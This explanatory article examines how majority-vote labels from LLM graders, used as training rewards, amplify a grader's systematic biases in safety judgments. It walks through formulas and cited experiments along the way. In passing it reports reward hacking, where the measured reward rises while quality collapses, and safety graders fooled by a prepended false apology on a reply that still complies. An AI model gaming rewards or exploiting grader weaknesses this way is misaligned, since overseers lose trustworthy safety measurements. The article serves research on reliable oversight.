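# Majority-vote labels as a reward signal, and how they amplify a grader's bias

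## Majority-vote labels, graders and rewards: the basic parts

A majority-vote label is the most frequent answer among several samples from a language model, used in place of a correct answer when nobody has supplied one. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a chatbot's reply to a medical question is safe. The reply gives the usual dose but leaves out a warning that some doctors would insist on. The engineer gives the reply to a grader, a language model that scores, compares or classifies a model's outputs, and asks it 25 times whether the reply is safe. The grader answers "safe" 15 times and "unsafe" 10 times, so the label is "safe". No clinician has checked the reply, and the label doesn't show how close the vote was.

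Engineers ask a grader more than once because it can give different verdicts on identical text. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran one grader ten times on each of 50 comparisons, with the randomness setting (the "temperature") at zero, and the verdicts varied on 20% of them. A split as close as 15 to 10 is unusual, though. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a grader judged eight times whether an AI agent had admitted leaving part of a task uncovered, and all eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of 774 runs.

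Votes are likely to be close on borderline medical replies, which people also find hard to judge. *TAF-MED* (2026) compared a GPT-4o grader with labels that two physicians had agreed on. The grader's F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.977 for safe replies and 0.946 for unsafe ones, but only 0.583 for the class in between. The physicians had disagreed on 94 of 1,200 replies before they conferred, and 69 of those disagreements involved the in-between class.

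### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. It generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies. Each sampled reply is called a rollout.

A reward is a number that the training program assigns to a rollout. For a math problem with a known answer, the program can check the rollout's final answer and assign 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is not. Safety has no answer key, so a grader often supplies the number.

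The program samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, scores each one, and compares the scores with the group's average. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make rollouts above the average a little more probable and those below it a little less. It repeats this over many prompts and steps. Because only differences within a group matter, a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward provides no training signal. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), on safety training for tool-using agents without ground-truth safety labels, gives this as a reason not to rely on a grader that only returns "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Its grader instead compares every pair of rollouts, and a rollout's reward is the number of comparisons it wins, with each tie counting as half a win.

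Many training runs also include a KL penalty of strength β, which slows the policy's drift from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. Neither this penalty nor any other part of the procedure checks the reward against the truth. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

### The vote and the reward as formulas

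Let a₁ to a_N be the final answers in N samples for one prompt. The majority-vote label, which the literature also calls a pseudo-label, is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The term in bold equals 1 when sample i gave answer a and 0 when it did not, so the sum counts the votes for a, and ŷ is the answer with the most votes. The reward for sample i is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

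The vote share is the fraction of samples that match ŷ, which is 0.6 in the medical case. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the rule for keeping only the winning answer, so a 15-to-10 vote and a 25-to-0 vote produce the same label.

Voting needs answers that a program can count. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) restricted their method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Free-text medical replies do not meet this condition, because two equally safe replies may hardly share a sentence. Verdicts on those replies are much easier to vote on than the replies themselves, because each verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe".

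A wrong majority label corrupts more of the rewards when there are only two possible verdicts than when answers are numerical. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained a model on problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. At the start, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so scattered that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the predictions. Most wrong samples therefore didn't match the wrong label and correctly earned 0, an effect that Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit". When the only choices are "safe" and "unsafe", all wrong verdicts on an item are the same, so if the label is wrong, every wrong verdict matches it and earns 1, while every correct verdict earns 0. This follows from the formula alone, and it is a reason to be cautious about applying results from mathematics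 to safety grading.

### Three arrangements

Majority voting is used in three arrangements, and its possible effects depend on which models produce the votes and whether those models are being trained.

| Voter | If the vote only answers or grades | If the vote sets a training reward |
|---|---|---|
| A policy, on its own answers | The policy stays fixed | The policy changes, and so do its later votes |
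| One grader, on its own verdicts | The grader stays fixed | The grader changes if its own verdicts earn the reward, and stays fixed if a separate policy earns it |
| A panel of different graders | The panel stays fixed | The panel changes only if its members are in training |

In the medical case, all the votes come from a single grader. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied this arrangement without any training, asking two OpenAI models to choose between the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the grader's own majority. Eleven votes were enough, on average, to recover the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability. Voting this way makes the grader's verdict more repeatable, but a consistently mistaken grader passes this test as easily as a good one.

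The label "safe" can then be used to train either of two models. An engineer can use it to reward the policy that wrote the medical reply, which teaches the policy to write more replies like it and leaves the grader unchanged. Or the engineer can reward the grader's own verdicts. The 15 "safe" verdicts get 1 and the 10 "unsafe" verdicts get 0, so the grader becomes more likely to return "safe" next time. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained graders in this second way, on general preference data and without human labels. For each pair of responses, the grader produced eight verdicts. The label combined their average with the average of the labels from earlier rounds, and each verdict got 1 for matching the label and −1 for contradicting it. Liang and colleagues also trained a plain majority-vote version for comparison.

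A panel pools the verdicts of different graders. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) built one from three model families (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) and used it only for grading. The panel voted when verdicts were correct or incorrect and averaged scores when graders rated from 1 to 5. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) also uses a panel only for grading, with the majority of three open-weight graders deciding its main safety results. All three agreed on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses. A panel whose members share mistakes provides less information than its size suggests, so analysts refer to its effective votes, the number of independent voters that would provide as much information.

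A method can train on a panel's discussions without using the panel's vote as the label. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had strong graders discuss 20,000 pairs of responses, then trained a smaller grader on only the discussions whose verdict matched a human label, which were fewer than half. Unlike the methods above, this one used human labels to decide which verdicts were correct.

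### From a way of answering to a live reward

Majority voting came into language-model research as a way to answer questions. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains of written reasoning for each problem and chose the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training or labels. They argued that this works because different correct lines of reasoning end at the same answer, while mistakes tend to end at different ones. They named the method self-consistency, a term that now also refers to the property it relies on, agreement among several samples from the same model on the same input.

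Later in 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues used the majority vote to select training data in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They drew 32 samples per question, kept the reasoning that led to the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on it. They related this to self-training, an older method in which a classifier labels new data and then learns from its own labels. They acknowledged that the majority answer is "not necessarily a correct answer", but found that on GSM8K, wrong majority answers tended to have low vote shares and so contributed few training examples.

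In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to prefer its most frequent answer over its least frequent one, giving more weight to votes won by a wider margin. They ran two rounds of training. The model's answers were more consistent after the first round, so for the second they raised the minimum vote share for GSM8K from 0.5 to 0.7. They also drew extra samples at a higher temperature, because answers that lost the vote had become hard to find.

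In 2025, Zuo and colleagues used the majority vote as a reward during training. For each prompt, they drew 64 samples from the current policy, took the majority answer as the label, and trained on 32 of the samples. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did much the same with 32 samples in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. In both methods the label comes from the current policy, so each update changes the policy that produces the next label. Both groups reported large gains in mathematics, but Shafayat and colleagues also saw accuracy collapse in longer runs while the reward kept rising.

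Majority-vote labels appeal mostly because they avoid the cost of human labels. Prasad and colleagues call human data a major bottleneck, and Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, list clinical diagnostics among the fields where human labels are often prohibitively expensive. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, add that reliable labels become harder to get, whatever the budget, as models reach or pass human expertise.

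Safety poses a further difficulty because experts may disagree with each other. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) asked two independent clinicians whether chatbots had responded appropriately to medical questions with details removed. On the same 50 items, one clinician approved 52% and the other 70%. Four AI graders approved between 66% and 84%. Using majority-vote labels avoids the expense of clinicians and the problem of their disagreement, but it also leaves out their judgment.

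### Prevailing views, systematic errors and amplification

The prevailing view is the answer or verdict that a model gives most often on an item before any training on votes. In the medical case it is probably "safe", though 25 samples are not quite enough to be sure. If the prevailing view is right, the "unsafe" verdicts are random errors that a larger vote will override, but if it is wrong, the error is systematic and more samples make the wrong label more certain.

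Agreement among answers does not show that they are correct. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical exam questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. Between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79% were wrong on a fourth, expert-level benchmark. Graders also err in different directions. Afrasyab's graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, whereas the main grader in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) labeled 44% of clinical responses unsafe, compared with 6.7% by the physicians' majority vote.

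Amplification is an increase in the probability of the prevailing view, caused by voting, by training on votes, or by both. If each of 25 independent verdicts has a 60% chance of being "safe", voting alone raises the chance of a "safe" result to about 85%. Training adds a feedback loop. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a popular but false answer that wins the vote, earns the reward, and takes a larger share of the vote in the next round. He et al. use "sharpening" for the general process in which training concentrates a model's probability on answers that were already likely. Sharpening helps when the model tends to be more confident in correct answers, and does harm otherwise.

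It is hard to tell how far a grader's mild bias carries through the vote and the reward into the trained model, or how much of that effect anyone can detect or bound when the grader is judging safety. Part of the difficulty is knowing when to trust the labels, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work lacks a formal account of this. One partial remedy is an audit set, a collection of items with trusted labels that developers keep out of training and use to measure a grader's errors. Few experiments have directly tested safety graders trained by majority vote. Most measurements of training on votes concern mathematics or general preferences, so their bearing on safety is largely inference.

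## What automated safety graders get wrong in a consistent direction

A majority vote corrects a grader's random errors but not its systematic ones. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that a grader's bias does not shrink with more calls. Systematic errors can come from the text, the instructions or the grader's own standard. A grader leans in one direction when these errors go the same way across many items, such as when it repeatedly calls unsafe replies safe.

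Rerunning a grader measures only the random part of its error. To find a consistent bias, researchers have to change a feature that should not matter and see whether the verdicts change, or compare the verdicts with trusted labels. Few safety studies both rerun the grader and test for bias in one of these ways.

### Apologies, invented sources, length and position

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, collected 2,303 pairs of model responses to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit material and child sexual abuse. Eleven graders from five model families judged which response in each pair was safer, or called a tie. The researchers then edited responses in ways they considered irrelevant to safety. One edit put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of a response that still complied. Other edits added an invented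 source, offered further help, or lengthened the text without changing its meaning. The researchers also swapped the order of the two responses.

The first test paired each response with an edited copy of itself, so the right verdict was always a tie. The score is the percentage of pairs the edited copy won minus the percentage it lost. The second test, which was closer to ordinary use, compared responses from two models and measured how far one model's win rate moved when all of its responses were edited. The table gives results for seven of the graders, in percentage points. In the last column, a positive number means the grader preferred whichever response came first.

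| Grader | Verdicts that changed on a rerun | Apology, against the unedited copy | Apology, change in win rate | Position, change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.0% | +40 | +5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | −2 | +1 | +13 |
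| Command R | 1.6% | −49 | −8 | 0 |

Nine of the eleven graders preferred the copy with the false apology, by 39 to 97 points. The effect was smaller when the two responses really differed, but it still reached 15 points for GPT-4 Turbo. Reruns moved win rates by no more than 0.6 points, so random variation can't explain these preferences. Mixtral 8x7B is the clearest case, because its verdicts did not change at all on reruns and it still preferred the apology by 40 points. A vote among its runs would repeat the same mistakes.

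The random part of a grader's error is small. It arises because, even at temperature zero, the server's arithmetic varies slightly with how it groups incoming requests. This can change the verdict when the grader rates the two responses almost equally.

Claude 3 Haiku prefers the second response it reads, so a fixed order pushes every vote the same way. An engineer can turn this bias into noise by alternating the order between runs, so that the preference helps each response equally often and roughly cancels out. Alternating the order doesn't cancel the effect of a false apology, because the apology is always in the same response.

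Lengthening a response changed win rates by less than 2.5 points, although earlier work on general-purpose grading had found that graders reward length. Adding an invented source never raised a model's win rate, and with some graders it lowered it by up to 8 points. It is debatable whether this penalty is an error, since a fake citation arguably makes misinformation more harmful.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also compared the graders with the majority of three human annotators. Agreement ranged from 62% to 71%, and no grader reached 60% on self-harm. Larger graders generally agreed more with people but were not consistently harder to mislead. A developer who checks only a grader's agreement with people could therefore miss its bias toward responses containing apologies.

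### The wording of the safety policy

Those graders date from 2024 or earlier. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested newer ones in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using records of AI agents' actions. Each grader read a record and a written safety policy, then returned "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers ran the same prompt three times at temperature zero, then reworded the policy and ran the prompt again. A rewording counted as equivalent only if three annotators agreed that it kept the policy's meaning.

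Rerunning a grader with nothing changed gave a different verdict in 0.7% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, with the other graders in between. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed a further 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but had no clear overall effect on GPT-5.4-mini or the larger GPT-5.6-sol. For DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front changed 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rerun noise.

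In one example, an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request, but under the original wording the grader called the record "unsafe" on all three reruns, so a majority vote would have given the wrong label. The grader switched to "safe" when the exceptions in the wording were moved, although they were irrelevant to the case.

Errors of this kind are systematic as long as the wording stays fixed, but they need not favor "safe" or "unsafe" overall. Two other changes did tend to favor one verdict. Listing the conditions for "safe" before those for "unsafe" pushed three of the graders toward "safe", though this change is not purely cosmetic because it also affects what a grader should assume by default. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly to "unsafe", though some of those flips must be rerun noise.

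Changing the policy itself had a far larger effect. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, and 515 of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". A grader's apparent leniency may therefore come from the policy in its prompt.

### Types of harm and languages

Graders can also apply different standards when given the same instructions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six graders GPT-4o-Mini's responses to 356 prompts. Of these prompts, 300 asked for advice or automated decisions on matters such as finance, visas and hiring, and 56 concerned violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. The graders answered yes or no on six criteria, which were whether each response refused, was safe, was helpful, explained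 itself, gave warnings and showed cultural sensitivity. The researchers repeated this with machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters because graders that call almost everything safe will usually agree, whether or not they can recognise danger. On the advice and decision prompts, the graders' safety verdicts matched 74% to 79% of the time, but alpha was slightly below zero in all six languages. On violence and related subjects, alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.61.

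Claude Haiku 4.5 was the outlier, finding most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. GPT-4o-Mini, which had written the responses, gave every one of them the same safety verdict in every language. Random inconsistency would not produce such a stable difference. Haiku's verdicts agreed moderately well across translations (an alpha of 0.58) and across paraphrases (0.65). Voting over repeated runs would mostly reproduce each grader's standard. The study had no trusted labels, so it cannot show which standard is right.

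The effect of language is harder to classify. The researchers did not report reruns on identical text, so some of the differences between translations may be random. They read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that the model had called an English response safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings. In general, this grader detected suitable content more reliably than missing content. If the same holds for medical advice, it would tend to miss that the dosage reply from the previous section lacks a warning.

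### Authorship labels and self-preference

Telling a grader who wrote something can change the score it gives. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using a task with no writing style to recognise. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. In the main test, the researchers told the grader that a selection was either its own or another language model's, regardless of which model had made it.

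Selections labeled "own" averaged about 4.9, whoever had made them, and those labeled "other" averaged about 4.5. Compared with unlabeled scores, the "own" label raised ratings and the "other" label lowered them. The gap is a systematic bias, since all ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label and the gap remained after averaging over thousands of runs.

Without labels, seven of the ten graders still gave their own selections higher average scores. But the estimated self-preference fell to 0.003 points once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each grader scored, and excluded two graders whose scores barely varied. This supports the common argument that a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

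Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, examined that reply using mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and calculated two probabilities:

$$\text{legitimate} = P(\text{own answer right} \mid \text{grader picks own answer})$$

$$\text{harmful} = P(\text{grader picks own answer} \mid \text{own answer wrong})$$

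On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices for its own answer were correct (the legitimate figure), but it also chose its own answer in 86% of the pairs where that answer was wrong (the harmful figure). Both figures can be high because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. If its answer is the right one in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it picks itself in all 96 and in about three of the other four, then about 97% of its choices for itself will be correct.

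So most of a strong model's self-preference is deserved, but when its own answer is wrong, its verdict is usually wrong too. A vote among its verdicts would probably confirm those mistakes. The rate of harmful self-preference tended to be higher for more capable models, and long reasoning before the verdict reduced it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar effect: when Claude Sonnet 4 had to choose between options, one of which was tied to itself, it favoured itself less with more reasoning, mainly because it more often recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

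None of these three studies measured self-preference in safety verdicts. A model that overlooks a danger when writing a reply may well overlook it again when grading that reply, but this is an inference from other kinds of tasks.

### What "bias" means when people disagree

Calling a grader biased requires a standard to compare it with, and safety has at least three.

A written policy is the most definite standard for judging a grader's verdicts. If a hospital's policy requires every dosage reply to carry a certain warning, a verdict of "safe" for a reply without it is an error, whatever individual doctors think. But policies differ, so a verdict that is wrong under one developer's policy may be correct under another's. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found no single broad safety protocol used consistently across leading models.

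Graders can also be judged against expert opinion, but the direction of their error can then depend on the expert. In Afrasyab's study of medical chatbots, the strictest of the four graders was more lenient than one clinician and stricter than the other.

A grader can also be measured against the spread of human views. If 60% of people consider a reply safe and 40% consider it unsafe, a grader that labels it safe every time matches the majority but not the split. By this standard, majority voting itself introduces bias, because it replaces a divided opinion with a single answer.

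Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, show how wide such divisions can be. They recruited a group of raters in the United States that was deliberately varied in age, race and ethnicity, then removed 19 for poor-quality work. The remaining 104 had each rated the same 350 conversations, in all of which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

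If a conversation divides the raters in exactly those proportions, its majority label is "safe", the same label it would have if all 104 people had found it safe. The label doesn't record that about 34 people thought it unsafe, or whether they came mostly from one group. If the label then sets a grader's training reward as the previous section described, every verdict that matches the minority's view receives a reward of 0.

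In the same dataset, the apparent direction of a grader's bias depends on whose labels are used as the standard. Trust-and-safety specialists also labeled the conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. The specialists chose "unsafe" where the majority chose "safe" on 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened on 4%. A grader that matched the majority perfectly would look very lenient to the specialists.

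Aroyo and colleagues prefer to call differences between raters "diversity" rather than bias, because the differences may carry information that a safety evaluation needs. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from careless rating. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found that at least some disagreement follows a pattern. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Recruiting more raters of the same kind would not average these differences away. But the pattern is weak, as personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when they included combinations of traits.

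Discarding disagreement may also make training less effective. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), training that preserved raters' disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than training on majority-vote labels. The researchers graded the results with GPT-4o-mini and report that its judgments agreed closely with those of human reviewers.

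### Repeated grading in published tools and datasets

Bloom is Anthropic's open-source tool for measuring tendencies such as sabotage and self-preservation. To test the consistency of its grading, Gupta and colleagues had graders score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4's scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied considerably, especially on self-preservation.

The researchers checked accuracy separately, using 40 transcripts they had scored by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, the highest of 11 graders. The researchers found no systematic error in the few large disagreements, but with only 40 transcripts across 12 types of conduct, they could have detected only a strong bias. They had also refined the grading instructions by studying mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and one other Claude model, which probably helped those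 two.

*Model Grading*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, describes a panel option in which a grade counts only if more than half of the graders return it. It warns that verdicts on borderline answers can change from run to run under default settings, and recommends a temperature of zero where possible and repeated runs to see how much the grades vary. This advice deals with random inconsistency. Inspect's default grader is also relevant to self-preference, because the model under evaluation grades its own answers if the user chooses no grader.

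*Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for building safety classifiers, uses the majority vote of three language models to label each response safe or unsafe. It also keeps every category of harm that any of the three named, so a dissenting model's view can appear in the categories but not in the safe-or-unsafe label. The builders chose the three models for how well their verdicts matched labels from WildGuard, an earlier safety-moderation project. Any bias in the WildGuard labels could therefore have passed into the new dataset, even where all three models agreed.

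## What taking a majority does to one grader's errors

Taking the majority of one grader's verdicts can make a label more or less accurate, depending on whether the grader is right more than half the time on that item. Haoyu Wang, Ru Wang and colleagues, in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give the mathematics for a model that votes on its own answers. The same mathematics applies to a grader that votes on whether a reply is safe.

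### Two parts of the error

Let ρ be the chance that one verdict on an item is right, and let m be the number of votes, which is odd to avoid ties. The grader's prevailing view is right if ρ is above ½ and wrong if ρ is below ½.

A majority-vote label can then be wrong in two ways. The prevailing view may itself be wrong, which Haoyu Wang and colleagues call population-majority bias. Or the prevailing view may be right, but the m verdicts happen to favor the other side. They call this finite-rollout variation. Let B equal 1 if the prevailing view is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that the label from m votes differs from the prevailing view. The chance U that the label is wrong is exactly

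$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V$$

When B is 0, U equals V, so the label is wrong only if the draw is unlucky. When B is 1, U equals 1 − V, and the label is wrong unless a lucky draw corrects it.

V shrinks quickly as votes are added:

$$V \le \exp\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

This bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. An item whose ρ is half as far from ½ needs four times as many votes for the same bound.

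B does not depend on the number of votes, m. More votes therefore push the error toward 0 on items where ρ is above ½ and toward 1 on items where it is below ½. Over a set of items, the error rate approaches the fraction of items on which the grader's most common answer is wrong. The paper's training method addresses only V, because without outside labels nobody can generally tell which items have B = 1.

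Take an unsafe reply that a grader calls "safe" 60% of the time, so that ρ is 0.4. With five votes, the label is wrong if three, four or five verdicts are wrong:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

The same sum for larger votes gives the rest of the table.

| Votes | Label wrong | Label right (V) | Upper bound on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 98% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 90% |
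| 25 | 85% | 15% | 61% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 13% |

The bound is loose at these sizes, so the exact sum is better for a small vote. If the grader were instead right 60% of the time, the two middle columns would swap, and 101 votes would give the right label 98% of the time.

### How well the assumptions fit a safety grader

The analysis assumes two possible answers, one of which is right. Verdicts of "safe" and "unsafe" fit this assumption once a developer has chosen a standard for what is right. With more than two answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question agree. Turning on reasoning mode in Qwen3 models, without changing their weights, raised that chance in all ten comparisons.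 For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. With only two possible verdicts, the chance is always 1 because only one verdict can be wrong.

In Althoubi's tests, reasoning did not make voting less useful overall. It also made the models more accurate, and the share of questions that fewer than half the samples got right fell by a factor of 2.7 on average.

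The analysis also assumes a fixed model and independent samples. Repeated runs of one untrained grader nearly meet these assumptions, since each run is a fresh draw on the same text. Errors that different graders share are a separate problem. But the assumptions hold for one item at a time, so they do not justify putting a grader's average accuracy into the formula as if ρ were the same for every item.

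*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) shows how inaccurate that shortcut can be. The paper's smallest grader, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of the comparisons in LLMBar, a deliberately misleading test of general response quality. If ρ were 0.463 on every item, five votes would lower accuracy to about 43%, but accuracy rose slightly, to 48.2%. Across the repeated votes tested on LLMBar, the shortcut had a median error of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a model that let ρ vary between items. For the Qwen3 graders, the fitted model implied that ρ was close to 0 or 1 on most items, which is why extra votes seldom changed a label.

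### A better average and a worse minority

Because ρ varies across items, taking a majority can help on most items and hurt on the rest. For example, ρ might be 0.9 on 90% of items and 0.4 on the other 10%.

| Votes | Accuracy on the 90% | Accuracy on the 10% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 85.0% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29% | 92.7% |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 15% | 91.5% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 2% | 90.2% |

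With 25 votes, errors on the minority slice rise from 60% to 85%, but a developer who looked only at the last column would think the grader had improved by more than six points.

Overall accuracy peaks at seven votes and then falls toward 90%, the share of items on which the grader's usual answer is right. It falls because the gain on easy items runs out sooner than the loss on hard ones. When the number of votes goes from seven to nine, easy items add about 0.17 percentage points to overall accuracy and hard items subtract about 0.23. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) derived a formula for the best number of votes in a similar mixture of easy and hard items, and it also gives about seven here. They observed the same rise and fall when GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions.

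In safety grading, the 10% could be a rare category of harm, or replies in a language for which the grader had little training data. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) compared safety classifiers with human labels on 1,440 responses from Arabic language models. Llama Guard 4 labeled 65% of them correctly, while labeling every response safe would have been correct for 58%. It caught only 23% of the unsafe responses, and only 2 of the 42 that were unsafe because of hate speech.

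These are shares of items from a single pass, so they do not give ρ for any one response, but they do limit what voting could achieve. If ρ averages 0.23 over the unsafe responses, fewer than 47% of them can have a ρ above ½, because a larger share would push the average above 0.23. Llama Guard 4 would then miss more than half of the unsafe responses even with unlimited votes. For hate speech it would miss more than 90%, although 42 responses are too few for a precise figure. This is an inference from arithmetic, and nobody has measured it by repeating the verdicts.

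### Measured effects of repeated votes

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measurement on graders. The researchers had graders read an AI agent's work and decide whether it met one written requirement, such as not revealing hidden instructions, then compared the verdicts with human labels. On records of coding agents, a majority of nine votes improved five of six graders by 0.6 to 4.0 points over a single vote. Most of the gain came in the first three to five votes.

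The sixth grader, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 0.6 points with three votes and lost 3.6 with nine. Peng and colleagues looked separately at the 19.8% of requirements that it had judged wrongly in most of its nine runs. Its accuracy on these fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven. Some of this fall is due to the selection, because Peng and colleagues used the same nine runs to select the requirements. This is also why accuracy with nine votes is exactly 0%.

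GPT-OSS-120B was already wrong about nine times in ten on those requirements, so voting could lower its accuracy there by at most about ten percentage points. Voting does the most damage on items where ρ is somewhat below ½, like the slice in the example, because the grader has more accuracy to lose there than on items it nearly always gets wrong.

Voting usually raises the average. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs agreed with human judgments better than a single run would be expected to, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it beat even the best single run. But the average can rise even when voting makes results worse on most items. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. With 64 votes instead of one, average accuracy rose from 34% to 37% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27% to 31% for Llama-3-8B, but the chance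 of a right answer fell on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. The average rose because large gains on a few questions, up to 70 points on one, outweighed the many losses.

None of these experiments measured the effect of repeated votes on safety verdicts in particular.

### Why a high vote share does not mean a correct label

If 23 of 25 verdicts agree, another 25 would almost certainly produce the same label, but that label may still be wrong. With two possible verdicts, a grader that is right 90% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time produce the same pattern of vote shares, so nobody can tell them apart without a trusted label. Studies of repeatability, such as Yagubyan's comparison of small votes with a grader's own 50-vote verdict, therefore measure V but not B.

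Vote share can still be useful if the grader's verdicts are inconsistent on the items it gets wrong. In the example with ρ of 0.9 and 0.4, nearly every 15-to-10 vote comes from the minority slice, and the winning verdict is right only about 12% of the time. A 23-to-2 vote is almost always right. But if ρ on the slice were 0.1, wrong labels would win by the same wide margins as right ones, and about one in ten 23-to-2 votes would produce a wrong label. A developer needs trusted labels to know which case applies.

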